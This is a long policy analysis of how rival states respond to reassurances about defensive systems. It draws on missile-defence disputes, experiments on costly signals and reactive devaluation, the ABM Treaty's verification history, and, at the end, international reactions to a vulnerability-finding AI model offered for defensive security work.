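| Russia and China and Golden Dome, May 2026 | Mostly plans | Rogue states and peers | Cordial between leaders | Hostile joint statement |

Present capability explains little of the pattern. One THAAD battery led to sanctions, while SDI, which was meant to defeat thousands of missiles, caused much less trouble between Washington and Beijing. If SDI had worked against the Soviet Union, it could easily have stopped China's few missiles. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Managing the Impact of Missile Defense on U.S.-China Strategic Stability* attributes China's relative calm partly to its "honeymoon" with the United States. China's standard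 for deterrence, which Wu found was lower in the mid-1980s, may also have helped, as may the knowledge that SDI was still at the research stage.

Whom the United States says its missile defences are aimed at seems to affect the arguments Russia and China use more than whether they object. The two countries protested jointly in 2016 and 2019, when Washington said its homeland system was not directed at them, and again after it dropped that claim in January 2025. The assurance therefore appears to have done little to reduce their protests. It might have had more effect on what they built, but too little time has passed since the change to tell, and Chinese construction was already well under way by then.

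The state of relations fits the first three cases quite well and also explains Peskov's mildness. It fits the joint statement of May 2026 less well, because the leaders were getting on. In November, AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) reported Xi saying that relations with the United States had been "generally stable and improved" during Trump's presidency, while Trump called Putin his friend. Military planners, who decide how many warheads would be enough, may trust a rival much less than their president appears to.

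Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, nine months after New START expired. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but gave no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has consistently refused three-way talks on cutting nuclear weapons because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Even a convincing assurance about American interceptors would not remove that objection.

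## Experiments on reassurance between adversaries

Experiments can compare, on a small scale, how people react with and without an offer of reassurance. The THAAD dispute doesn't allow that comparison because it happened only once, with the American offer of a briefing. Some experiments test whether people believe a signal, some whether they discount it because of its source, and some whether seeing a dispute from the rival's side makes them calmer.

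### Do costly signals convince people?

In Yoder and Haynes's test of Kydd's model, 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, played a game for money in a laboratory at Purdue University. The experimenters paired them at random and assigned each player the role of "benign" or "hostile". Benign players earned the most, a dollar, if both players cooperated, while hostile players earned the most if they defected and their partner cooperated. Anyone who cooperated with a defector earned nothing.

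Players knew their own type but only the probability (one in three, one in two or two in three) that their partner was benign. Each pair played two rounds. The stakes in the first round ranged from a fifth to double those in the second, so cooperating at the start could carry little risk or a lot. Between rounds, players guessed their partner's type and said how sure they were.

The signals worked in the way Kydd predicted, but not nearly as well. At the lowest stakes, many hostile players cooperated too, and benign players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative moves. At the highest stakes, benign players made nearly 85 per cent of them, and cooperation raised the partner's trust by more, but benign players were generally unwilling to take the risk. Middling stakes gave the best results, but even then two benign players both cooperated in the second round only a little over 40 per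 cent of the time, or 54 per cent if their initial trust was high. Benign pairs that began with low trust failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even at middling stakes, whereas in Kydd's model benign states can reassure each other however little they trust each other at first.

Some of this caution made sense. With these payoffs, a benign player gains by cooperating in the second round only if the partner is more likely than not to cooperate too. If two-thirds of partners are benign and the hostile ones all defect, cooperation is worthwhile only if at least three-quarters of the benign ones cooperate. A fairly small number of fearful players can therefore justify fear in the rest. But many players were more fearful than the odds warranted. When cooperating in the first round would have paid better, benign players still defected 43 per cent of the time. In one high-trust version,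 cooperating at the start was worth 91 cents on average, compared with 65 cents for defecting. Players who defected needlessly guessed their partner's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for those who cooperated.

For missile defence, this suggests that a verified cap would lower a suspicious rival's estimate of the threat, but by less than Bayes' rule implies. The students also had an easier task than any government, because the experimenters told them the odds and the payoffs.

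The type of cost a signal carries may also matter. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, asked 1,707 American adults about a country that threatens war over territory. He varied how much the threat cost the country, on a scale from 0 to 10, and when the country incurred that cost. Respondents rated how likely the country was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The table gives their average ratings.

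| When the sender pays | No cost | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In advance, with no refund | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Only if it backs down | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| In instalments, whatever happens | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| In advance, with a refund if it carries out the threat | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

In the first three rows, a small cost was no more convincing than no cost. A large cost clearly helped in the first two, but the rise from 4.00 to 4.35 in the third could easily be due to chance. Only the refundable cost made a threat more credible even when small. The equivalent for missile defence would be a deposit that the builder gets back if it keeps to a cap. Paying to host inspectors every year is closer to the instalments, which had the weakest effect, although inspectors would also provide information of their own.

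These figures are a poor guide to how much a real concession would matter. Quek tested threats, and people may judge promises differently. The wording also had a large effect. Although a cost of zero is the same in every row, the average ratings at that cost range from 3.11 to 4.45. That gap is wider than the effect of raising the cost from 0 to 10 in three of the four rows.

In Quek's earlier experiments on costs paid in advance, determined senders were more willing to pay, but receivers were no more likely to back down in response. Officials who have fought domestic opposition to a concession may similarly overestimate how much it will impress a rival.

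People may also react more strongly to hostile acts than to friendly ones. Kim (2021) surveyed a representative sample of Americans for *Quick on the Draw*. Respondents saw the mobilisation of a small part of another country's army as a sign of real hostility, but they did not see the withdrawal of even a large part as conciliatory. Some doubt about a withdrawal is sensible because the troops can return, but a mobilisation can be reversed too. If Russian officials think the same way, Washington probably undercut any reassurance from cancelling the fourth phase of its European missile defence by announcing 14 more interceptors for Alaska on the same day.

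Voters may punish a leader for breaking a public promise. In *Type II Audience Costs* (2017), Quek used an experiment to break down the support that leaders lose when they enter a conflict after promising not to fight. He suggests that such promises could reassure other states. A promise to limit missile defence would probably reassure them less, because many voters would welcome more protection and might reward a president who broke it.

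### Does the source spoil the message?

Reactive devaluation is the tendency to think less of a proposal because an adversary made it. Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger discussed it in *Barriers to Conflict Resolution* (1991). Maoz, Ward and colleagues tested it with real peace plans in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (2002). In their first study, Israeli Jews rated an Israeli-written plan lower when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians than when they attributed it to Israel's government.

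In a second study by Maoz and colleagues, both Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs rated a Palestinian plan lower when they thought it came from the other side. Jewish hawks also thought a plan attributed to their own government, which was dovish at the time, was relatively bad for their people and good for their adversaries. Jewish doves did not. A state's own experts may therefore fail to reassure its hawks if the hawks consider them soft.

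Someone who cannot tell whether a proposal's terms are good can reasonably suspect that an opponent wrote them to its own advantage. A calculation should raise less of this suspicion than a peace plan, since the rival's engineers can rerun it. In their third study, Maoz and colleagues explored whether people interpret the same terms differently depending on who proposed them. If they do, an assurance that a system is only for "regional defence" leaves much more room for suspicious readings than a burnout velocity of 4.5 kilometres per second.

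In December 2022, Lin and Ralston tested reassuring messages from China on 1,270 American foreign policy experts and 1,931 members of the public (*The Elusive Consensus*, 2026). The messages concerned the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building ports, railways and other infrastructure abroad, which some American analysts see as a route to military access. All participants read that China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, had called concerns about the programme overstated. One group read only this, while the others also read one of three reasons: that China was waiving and restructuring African debts, that everyone could gain from the programme, or that the United States invested in Africa too.

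Lin and Ralston found little sign of an American consensus on how threatening the programme was or how to interpret China's signals. An assurance to the United States may therefore have more than one audience, and so may an assurance to China.

Lin and Ralston intended the debt relief to be a costly signal because China would lose money by it. But respondents had only Wang's word that China was granting the relief, so those who distrusted him had no reason to believe that China had lost anything. A cap on interceptors has the same weakness if only the state building them can verify it.

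### Does it help to see the rival's side?

Diplomats often advise governments to put themselves in a rival's place. *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (Kertzer, Brutger and Quek 2024) tested this advice on members of the Chinese and American publics. Respondents in both countries, and especially in China, showed the kind of thinking that drives the security dilemma. Taking the other side's perspective changed people's policy preferences, often towards escalation rather than cooperation. Kertzer, Brutger and Quek think it can backfire when people feel that the other side threatens their identity or goals. For example, someone who imagines an adversary's view and sees what looks like a plan to take their territory has no reason to feel less threatened.

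Some evidence points the other way. *Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), a non-peer-reviewed reanalysis of data from China and the United States, reports that perspective-taking reduced support for escalation, though little of the effect came from a better understanding of the security dilemma. In *Perspective Taking through Partisan Eyes*, a survey experiment with 6,292 respondents, imagining the view of China or India modestly raised support for international cooperation on climate change or nuclear weapons. The whole increase came from people with weak party loyalties. Considering China's view of a shared treaty may be easier than considering its view of a dispute only one side can win, which could explain part of the disagreement between studies.

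These results are also relevant to professional training. In a monograph for the US Army War College, Abbe (2026) considers perspective-taking necessary in competition with China but warns that it can amplify conflict. American observers tend to project their own outlook onto China, and Chinese observers tend to see the United States as an adversary. During the THAAD dispute, an American request that Beijing consider how Seoul felt about North Korea's missiles might therefore have persuaded some Chinese officials and annoyed others.

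In *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, Bell and Quek (2025) surveyed the American and Chinese publics in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted respondents to consider four things that might ease the security dilemma: that outsiders can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones, that the two economies depend on each other, that both countries have nuclear weapons, and that each side's fear feeds the other's. None of the prompts easily reduced respondents' sense of threat.

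This finding weakens the case for reassuring a rival by explaining that defensive weapons are different. It weakens Jervis's argument about distinguishability less, because he was writing about postures that really do differ. Reminding someone of the general idea that defensive weapons are different is not the same as showing them an interceptor that cannot reach their missiles.

### From students to governments

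The experiments tested students and survey panels rather than the officials who run nuclear forces. Yoder and Haynes argue that officials are probably more rational than undergraduates, so if costly signals affected the students as predicted, they should affect officials too. By the same reasoning, officials might be less needlessly fearful than the students. But Yoder and Haynes also cite Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz, who found that military officers and undergraduates differed in how they gathered information and made choices.

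Political elites and the public often respond to experiments more similarly than critics assume. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Kertzer compared 162 pairs of results in which researchers had given both groups the same treatment, and concluded that political scientists had exaggerated the gap between them. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (2018), Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon reported an experiment with members of the Israeli parliament. Costly signals affected how these politicians judged an adversary's resolve, as they did with the public. How credible a politician found a signal depended on their general views on foreign policy, not on their military or political experience.

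This similarity between experts and the public may not hold for technical assurances. Most voters cannot check a missile's trajectory, but a missile engineer can, so a calculation might persuade only the engineer. Neither the Israeli politicians nor Lin and Ralston's experts had to judge any engineering. Both groups also came from countries where researchers can recruit officials fairly freely. Similar studies of Chinese and Russian nuclear planners, whose beliefs are the ones at issue, would be much harder to arrange.

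Officials also decide in groups, and discussion does not seem to correct the relevant errors. In *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making* (2022), Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues found across three large experiments that groups were as susceptible as individuals to biases including reactive devaluation. In *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), Wayne, Mukaigawara and colleagues found that groups began with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did and changed their minds less when given new information. Those groups were judging resolve rather than harmlessness, but if groups handle reassurance in the same way, a committee that starts out suspicious will be harder to persuade than its members would be separately.

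Professional pressure could make reassurance even harder. In a draft paper, *Under Pressure*, Cerny and Truex (2024) surveyed nearly 500 American foreign policy and national security professionals about China. Their opinions were quite varied, but about a quarter had noticed professional pressure, and many participants described a degree of groupthink or "hawkflation". An expert who privately accepts a Chinese assurance may therefore not say so in a meeting, in which case an anonymous survey would make the expert's government look easier to reassure than it is.

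### An experiment on a technical assurance

None of these experiments gave people a technical assurance about a named defensive system. A suitable experiment could ask Chinese respondents about the SM-3 Block IIA and American respondents about a Chinese interceptor. Each country's sample would include members of the public, missile engineers and as many current or former officials as the researchers could recruit.

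The experimenters would vary the evidence offered for the assurance. One group of respondents would read only a statement that the interceptor cannot stop their country's missiles. A second would also see the calculation, with its speeds, launch sites and trajectories. A third would learn that inspectors had confirmed a limit on the interceptors' numbers and locations. The experimenters would separately vary who vouches for the assurance: the rival's government, the respondent's own experts, or a joint panel like the one the American and Russian academies set up. That makes nine versions, plus a control version with only a description of the system.

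Besides rating how threatened they feel, respondents should say whether the system could stop their missiles now, whether it could in ten years, and what they think the rival intends. They should then divide a fixed military budget between new missiles and other things. If the calculation changed only their answer about the system's current capability, it would have settled the technical question without reassuring them, as the commitment problem predicts. If they believed the calculation when it came from their own experts but not when it came from the rival, that would be reactive devaluation.

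Some respondents should get a calculation with a serious error. If the assurance calms people just as well with the error as without it, it is persuasive but gives a sensible government no reason to relax. The engineers ought to catch the error, and it is worth testing in groups whether they can then convince the officials.

Quek's results imply a standard deviation of about 1.9 points on his seven-point scale. If answers here varied as much, the experimenters would need roughly 230 people per version, or about 2,300 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a half-point difference between any two versions. With only as many experts as Lin and Ralston had, the experimenters could still detect a difference of about 0.4 points between the three sources by combining the versions that share a source.

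A month later, the experimenters could contact all the participants again and tell half of them that the interceptor had just hit an ICBM-class target in a test, as the SM-3 did in 2020. Comparing the two halves would show whether this news weakens an assurance based on an inspected limit less than one based on a calculation.

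## The treaty record: limits on defences that a rival could check

For thirty years Washington and Moscow accepted legal limits on their missile defences and checked each other's compliance mostly by satellite. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 barred each side from defending its whole territory or building "a base for such a defense". It allowed each side to defend two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of ICBM silos. Each area could have up to 100 launchers and 100 interceptors within a radius of 150 kilometres, which is less than 1 per cent of the area of the continental United States. A 1974 protocol reduced the two areas to one. The Soviet Union kept the area around Moscow, and the United States kept one around a silo field.

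Most of the other rules were there to make any expansion slow and easy to see.

| Rule | What a rival could see |
|---|---|
| No more than 100 launchers, all in one area | Silos and roads, which satellites could photograph and count |
| New early-warning radars only on the edge of the country, facing outwards | Very large buildings, whose position and direction showed in photographs |
| No interceptors based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers | Flight tests and deployments, though not early design work |
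| No testing of air-defence missiles against long-range missiles | The target and the interceptor in flight, which radars could track |
| No launchers that reload rapidly | Very little, unless a crew practised in the open |

The radar rule mattered most for breakout. A state could store interceptors in a warehouse, but it could not hide a radar the size of an office block, and a nationwide defence would not work without such radars. According to Powell's *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, American officials in 1988 all agreed that the rule was essential, though they disagreed about almost everything else in a dispute over a Soviet radar. They reasoned that such radars took years to build and so gave warning.

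Each side checked compliance with its own national technical means, such as satellites, rather than inspectors. Each also promised not to interfere with the other's means or deliberately hide things from them. The Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance* notes that no earlier treaty had banned such interference. The two sides discussed ambiguous cases in a joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission. This largely avoided the transparency–security trade-off, since satellites could observe the outside of a radar but not its circuits, and would have been overhead anyway.

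It also helped that only an enormous violation would have been dangerous, and one that large would have been hard to hide. Under the plans of the late 1960s, American missiles were to carry nearly 7,000 warheads. If the Soviet Union had hidden 100 extra interceptors and each had stopped one warhead, the United States would have lost less than 2 per cent of those warheads.

China had no such margin, because the hundred interceptors the treaty allowed the United States could have stopped the few long-range missiles China had in the 1980s. The 44 ground-based interceptors that worry Beijing today are fewer than half that number, but they would have broken the treaty because they defend the whole country from sites the treaty did not allow.

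### A radar in the wrong place

In July 1983 an American satellite detected a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. Construction had been under way for several years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. An American imagery report, since declassified by the CIA, put the radar about 760 kilometres from the nearest border. It faced north-east, across thousands of kilometres of Soviet territory. The treaty required early-warning radars to be on the edge of the country and face outwards, so the photographs came close to proving a violation on their own.

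Moscow shrewdly replied that the radar tracked satellites. A statement agreed alongside the treaty exempted large radars built for tracking objects in space. Most of the treaty's rules concerned things a camera could record, but this exemption depended on a radar's purpose.

The claim was only partly true. Podvig (2002) found in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* that Soviet planners had wanted all their early-warning radars to help track objects in orbit as well. But the government had approved the Krasnoyarsk radar in September 1979 as part of an early-warning plan, to cover a gap in the north-east through which American submarines in the Pacific could fire. A legal site would have been on the remote north-eastern coast, where building was far harder.

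American officials agreed that the radar was illegal but not on how dangerous it was. In *The Soviets and SDI* (1986), Robert Gates, then deputy director of the CIA, called the claim that it was for tracking satellites "preposterous" and said that it closed the last gap in Soviet early warning. He worried more about the whole network of nine new radars. The Soviet Union was also developing parts for interceptor sites that crews could set up in months, so with the radars in place it might be able to build a nationwide defence quickly.

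Gordon (1986), in *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'*, reports that the CIA's analysts were divided over whether the radar would be much use in such a defence. It was large and fixed, so an attacker could destroy it, and nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere might blind it. It was also rather imprecise. Radars of its type used wavelengths of 1.5 to 2 metres and a receiving antenna 80 metres across, which gives a beam roughly 45 kilometres wide at a distance of 2,000 kilometres. Operators can locate a target more precisely than the beam's width, but other radars would have had to guide the interceptors.

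In September 1987 the Soviet government let three Democratic congressmen, four congressional aides and two scientists spend four hours at the site. The visitors took about 1,000 photographs, more than two hours of video and some samples of concrete. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987) reported that they found shoddy construction, no protection against nuclear blast and at least two years of work still to do. They thought the radar was unlikely ever to serve a missile defence and said that it did not yet violate the treaty. According to Asia Times, their written report also said that, as an early-warning radar, it broke the letter of the treaty but not its spirit.

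The State Department welcomed the visit but did not change its finding. It was right on the legal question, which depended on where the building stood and which way it faced, not on what was inside. The visitors were probably right about the building's purpose. A rule about location is easy to check, but whether a state follows it does not reliably show how dangerous that state is or what it is planning.

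Moscow's false explanation of the Krasnoyarsk radar hurt it more than the radar helped. On 24 December 1986 Vitalii Kataev (1986), the official whose papers Podvig used to study the Soviet response to Star Wars, wrote in an internal note that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty. He gave the real reason for it, coverage of the north-east, and noted that the Americans were disputing the official explanation. Nine months later the hosts at Krasnoyarsk were still telling the congressmen that the radar tracked satellites. American intelligence already believed that it filled a gap in early warning, so an honest answer in 1983 would have matched Washington's own assessment.

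The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, finally told his parliament in October 1989 that the radar, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid", had openly violated the treaty. He implied that the military had misled the country's leaders, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989). That may have been true at first, but given Kataev's note, it is a poor excuse for the last three years. A senior State Department official said that the more candid Moscow was about such things, "the greater the degree of confidence".

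### Catching a violation and responding to it

The radar gives a rough measure of how much warning the treaty provided. The Soviet government approved the project in 1979. The Americans found it in 1983 and expected it to be working in 1987. Satellites therefore missed the first half of an eight-year project, but the United States still had about four years to respond. A rival that could add missiles in four years would have had just enough time, and in practice somewhat longer, because the Soviet Union would still have needed the interceptors.

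Washington never used the time to build anything in response. By the summer of 1988 the Reagan administration was debating whether to declare a "material breach", which would have given it the right to suspend the treaty. Twenty senators urged the president to declare one. But according to Powell, no agency had proposed suspending any part of the treaty, and officials had no particular weapon they wanted to build in reply. Opponents of the declaration warned that announcing a breach and then doing nothing would look weak.

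In Coe and Vaynman's model, detection deters cheating only if punishment follows. Here the punishment was the loss of other agreements. Both options that White House staff drafted for Reagan ruled out new treaties on offensive and space weapons until Moscow dealt with the radar. The Soviet Union first offered to dismantle the radar if Washington promised not to leave the ABM Treaty for an agreed period, according to the Foreign Relations of the United States' *Memorandum of Conversation*. It also complained about American radars in Greenland and England. It eventually gave up the radar without that promise, and Shevardnadze told parliament that this opened the way to a treaty on long-range weapons.

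The case supports critics who say that democracies are slow to act on violations, since a violation visible from space took six years to settle. But work on the radar had stopped well before the admission, and the radar never operated.

### A line drawn by speed

The ABM Treaty covered defences against "strategic" missiles but not those against shorter-range missiles, known as theatre defences, and it did not define the exact boundary between the two. After Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia in 1991, the United States began to want theatre defences good enough to have some theoretical ability against long-range missiles too. It sought an agreement that would keep these systems outside the treaty, while Russia wanted one that would limit their capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*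 (2000).

The resulting demarcation agreements, signed in September 1997, set a dividing line of 3 kilometres per second for interceptors and limited test targets to a speed of 5 kilometres per second and a range of 3,500 kilometres. Systems with slower interceptors were legal if their tests stayed within the target limits. Systems with faster interceptors had to meet the same limits and could not be based in space. Each government would still judge for itself whether its faster systems complied with the treaty, so the disagreement remained for the systems that Russia feared most.

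The two limits on targets are almost equivalent, because a missile needs a speed of slightly over 5 kilometres per second to fly 3,500 kilometres. A missile flying from Vypolzovo to Washington needs about 6.7 kilometres per second. The agreements therefore left a wide gap between the hardest permitted test and a real Russian attack. Radars could measure the target's speed during the test, so nobody needed to look inside the interceptor.

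The negotiators also tried to stop states from relabelling interceptors as other missiles. Under the Standing Consultative Commission's *Second Agreed Statement Relating to the Treaty* (1997), any missile that its owner had tested even once against a ballistic target would count as an interceptor in all its launches. The rules on sharing information would apply to a new fast system at least 180 days before its first planned launch, and its owner would then have up to 30 days to supply the first details. The definition of speed was the weakest point. According to the State Department's *Fact Sheet on First Agreed Statement* (1997), the 3-kilometre-per-second threshold applied to the highest speed an interceptor had "demonstrated", so an owner could stay below it by testing the interceptor at less than its full speed.

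Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin had gone further in one respect when they met in Helsinki that March. They declared that neither country had plans for theatre interceptors faster than 5.5 kilometres per second on land or 4.5 at sea, according to the Public Papers of the Presidents (1997), but this was a statement of plans and did not set a limit. The speeds are close to those that dominated the later quarrel over Europe.

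The agreements never took effect because each legislature's approval came to depend on the other's. The second agreement could enter into force only together with a memorandum naming Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan as the Soviet Union's successors in the ABM Treaty. Many senators disliked the memorandum because it would preserve a treaty they wanted to end and give four countries a say in any amendment. According to the Arms Control Association, Clinton promised to submit it but never did. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, Russia's parliament approved START II, a treaty to cut long-range nuclear forces, on the condition that the Senate accept the demarcation agreements first.

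Some members of Congress also objected on the merits, because they thought the Pentagon would weaken its theatre defences to avoid arguments with Moscow. Others thought the agreements allowed so much defence that they would undermine the treaty they were meant to save.

### Withdrawal, and a treaty with one sentence on defences

Either party could leave the ABM Treaty on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had endangered its supreme interests. George W. Bush's administration considered the treaty out of date and an obstacle to missile defence, as the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control* explains. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001, and the United States left on 13 June 2002, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. Russia declared START II void the next day.

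Six months' notice of withdrawal is short compared with the years it takes to build a radar. In practice Russia had longer, because the first interceptor did not go into an Alaskan silo until July 2004. Russia did not respond with an immediate build-up. In May 2002, between the notice and the withdrawal, Bush and Putin signed a short treaty that committed both countries to cut their deployed long-range warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200. Russia could stay calm because it had a large arsenal and the American defence would be small for years, but it no longer had any legal reason to expect the defence to stay small.

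New START, signed in 2010, did not restore limits on missile defences. In its preamble, both governments recognised a link between offensive and defensive arms that would matter more as nuclear forces shrank. They also stated that current defences did not undermine either side's offensive forces. This was in effect a technical assurance, but the word "current" meant that it did not cover future defences. The treaty did not limit the number, speed or location of interceptors. It only barred each side from putting interceptors into launchers for long-range missiles, or long-range missiles into launchers for interceptors.

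The treaty was much stricter about offensive weapons, allowing up to 18 inspections a year and requiring regular exchanges of data on missiles, bombers and their bases. Russian officers could inspect an American missile base but had no right to count the interceptors in Alaska. When the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, it was the last agreement in force in which Washington formally accepted that defences affect what offensive weapons a rival needs to keep.

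### What new limits could show a rival

Most proposals for new limits use some mixture of the old ingredients. They differ a good deal in how much warning they would give.

Measuring an interceptor's burnout velocity would be one of the easier steps, and the measurement could be quite crude. If an interceptor in Poland needs at least 5.5 kilometres per second and the SM-3 IIA reaches about 4.5, it would still be too slow even if the measurement were off by 0.2. The owner would reveal how large an area the interceptor can defend, which could help Iran choose a path around it, but would not have to reveal how the interceptor finds its target. The rival could choose which interceptor from the stock to fire, to guard against the owner understating its speed in tests. A faster version would need its own flight tests, so a rival with good radars would probably have some years of warning before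 many were in service. The measurement would not address how many interceptors the owner has or where its ships could take them.

A cap on numbers would work well for ground-based interceptors because satellites can count silos and adding interceptors is slow. The 14 extra interceptors that Washington announced in 2013 took about four years to install. A cap on SM-3s would be harder to verify. Twenty would fit into about a fifth of one destroyer's launch tubes, and inspectors who opened the tubes would also learn how many Tomahawks the ship carried. Fired in pairs, twenty hidden SM-3s could stop about ten Chinese warheads, a large loss if only 60 survived a first strike.

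Inspectors could count missiles at the factory gate instead. Under the INF Treaty, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived beside an American one in Utah. Similar teams would learn how fast the missiles were being built and how large they were without boarding a warship. At the planned 12 a year, the United States would need more than eight years to build another 100 SM-3 IIAs, and inspectors would notice a faster rate within months. They would still have to trust, or separately check, the owner's count of missiles already built.

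Limits on location are much weaker for ships than for fixed sites. To check compliance, the rival would need to know where the ships were, and that information would also help it target them. Suppose a treaty kept missile-defence ships 1,800 kilometres from the places where they could intercept Chinese missiles. At 20 knots, the ships could reach those places in about two days. China would see the violation coming but could not build any more missiles in that time. It could only put its forces on alert, which might make a crisis worse. The ABM Treaty avoided this problem by banning sea-based defences.

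For interceptors in orbit, a ban would also be easier to check than a cap. China can track satellites but may not be able to tell an interceptor from another satellite of the same size. Keeping ten interceptors within reach of a launch site would take 2,300 in orbit. A country launching 50 a week, a purely illustrative rate, could put them all up in under a year, whereas the Krasnoyarsk radar would have taken eight years to build. A ban on testing interceptors against missiles would give an earlier warning, because the first test would come before mass production and other countries would probably see it.

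Data exchange would require the United States to disclose less new information than its rivals. The 1997 package provided for yearly exchanges of detailed information on theatre-defence plans, according to the Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents (1997). Washington already publishes much of this in its budget, including how many interceptors it plans to buy. China publishes far less and might have to reveal much more in return. Declarations cannot reveal breakout if the owner lies in them, but they give rivals specific claims to check against intelligence from satellites and spies. Moscow's account of the Krasnoyarsk radar is an example of a false declaration that backfired.

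Joint early warning would be useful for other reasons, but Russia would learn almost nothing from it about whether American factories were preparing to make more interceptors. Arbatov and Dvorkin's *Missile Defense*, a 2013 book from the Carnegie Moscow Center, lists the proposals that American, Russian and other experts discussed after 2010, including a centre for sharing data on missile launches, joint exercises and a joint assessment of missile threats. A data centre could prevent a false alarm, and a shared assessment might settle whether Iran's missiles justified the defence. Each side would also reveal something about what its sensors could and could not see.

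With China, any limit on defences would probably have to be part of a trade. One idea in Zhao and Stefanovich's volume is a ceiling on China's stockpile in exchange for a ceiling on deployed American strategic forces, including missile defences. Wu's proposal would require only that China not expand its arsenal. A ceiling on the stockpile would be harder to check because it would cover stored warheads, which satellites cannot count. China has long relied on secrecy to protect its smaller force, so inspectors at its warhead stores might worry Beijing more than American interceptors do. The United States would have less to fear from showing its silos in Alaska, and would be asking China to give up more secrecy than it gave up itself.

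In 2022 the United States offered to discuss checks on the launch tubes in Romania and Poland. These checks would have been simpler than any of the arrangements above because they involved two fixed sites. They would have addressed Russia's complaint about cruise missiles but not its fear of interceptors.

### Verification and trust

Supporters of verification often say it builds trust. Each successful check gives a rival some reason to think the other side means to comply, and officials who meet regularly learn how to settle disputes. Sceptics reply that only governments already on good terms will agree to be checked, so the trust comes from friendlier relations rather than from the checks.

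The Krasnoyarsk case fits the sceptics' view fairly well. Satellites found the radar in 1983, when relations were very poor, and the two sides argued about it until Gorbachev's government wanted a settlement. The Soviet Union opened the building to visitors in 1987, but this did not persuade the Reagan administration. Visitors and officials looked at much the same evidence and reached the conclusions they already favoured. Confidence grew in 1989 because the Soviet government admitted that the radar violated the ABM Treaty.

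But the treaty's history does not fit their argument. The treaty survived the worst years of the 1980s, Star Wars and a serious violation. The American government ended it because it wanted defences the treaty banned, even though Bush and Putin were on good terms and about to sign another arms treaty. Good relations did not produce a replacement either. Russia and NATO agreed to work together on missile defence in November 2010, when relations were the best they had been in years, but Arbatov and Dvorkin record that the talks had reached an impasse by the following summer.

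New START's inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty, blaming American support for Ukraine, though it said it would keep to the numerical limits. The United States could still photograph Russian silos but could no longer send inspectors to look inside them.

So relations between the two governments seem to matter most for verification that needs the host country's cooperation. Satellites can count silos even when relations are poor. This kind of verification does not require much trust, and there is little evidence that it creates much. It is useful because a government that expects several years' warning of a threat can leave some missiles unbuilt without trusting its rival. Large radars and silos gave that much warning, but ships do not, and mass-produced satellites may not either.

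## Rival reactions to AI offered for defence

A rival may be able to watch a large radar being built over several years, but it usually learns about a new AI model only when the maker announces it. On 7 April 2026, the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding flaws in software. According to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of Chinese reactions, the model had found and repaired a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used library for handling video. Anthropic said that some of these abilities came from general improvements in the model rather than deliberate training.

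Anthropic did not release Mythos to the public, but gave a limited version to selected partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, for "defensive security work" under a programme called Project Glasswing. On 2 June it extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Partners had by then found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to WinBuzzer's *The NSA Is Reportedly Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model For Cyberattacks* (2026).

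On the ladder of assurances, this was a statement of purpose made mainly to customers and the public, not a technical assurance to Beijing. Anthropic did not claim that Mythos was unable to attack Chinese networks, and the claim would have been false. In March, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had reported that the company was privately warning American officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. The case therefore tests whether a weaker assurance, a defensive label with restricted access, will calm a rival that has no access.

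### Why repair and attack begin with the same work

Defenders and attackers start looking for a software flaw in the same way. They read the code for places where the program uses data it should have checked first, then write an input that triggers the mistake. Next they test whether the failure would let an outsider read private data or run commands. A defender does this because the owner needs to know how urgent the repair is. The work differs only after this test, when a defender rewrites the faulty code and an attacker turns the input into a reliable tool for breaking in.

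Repairing a flaw can also help attackers, because comparing the old and new versions of a program often reveals where the flaw was, and many users are slow to install updates. If partners find 100 serious flaws a week and each stays open for 13 weeks, then at any moment they know of about 1,300 ways into other people's computers.

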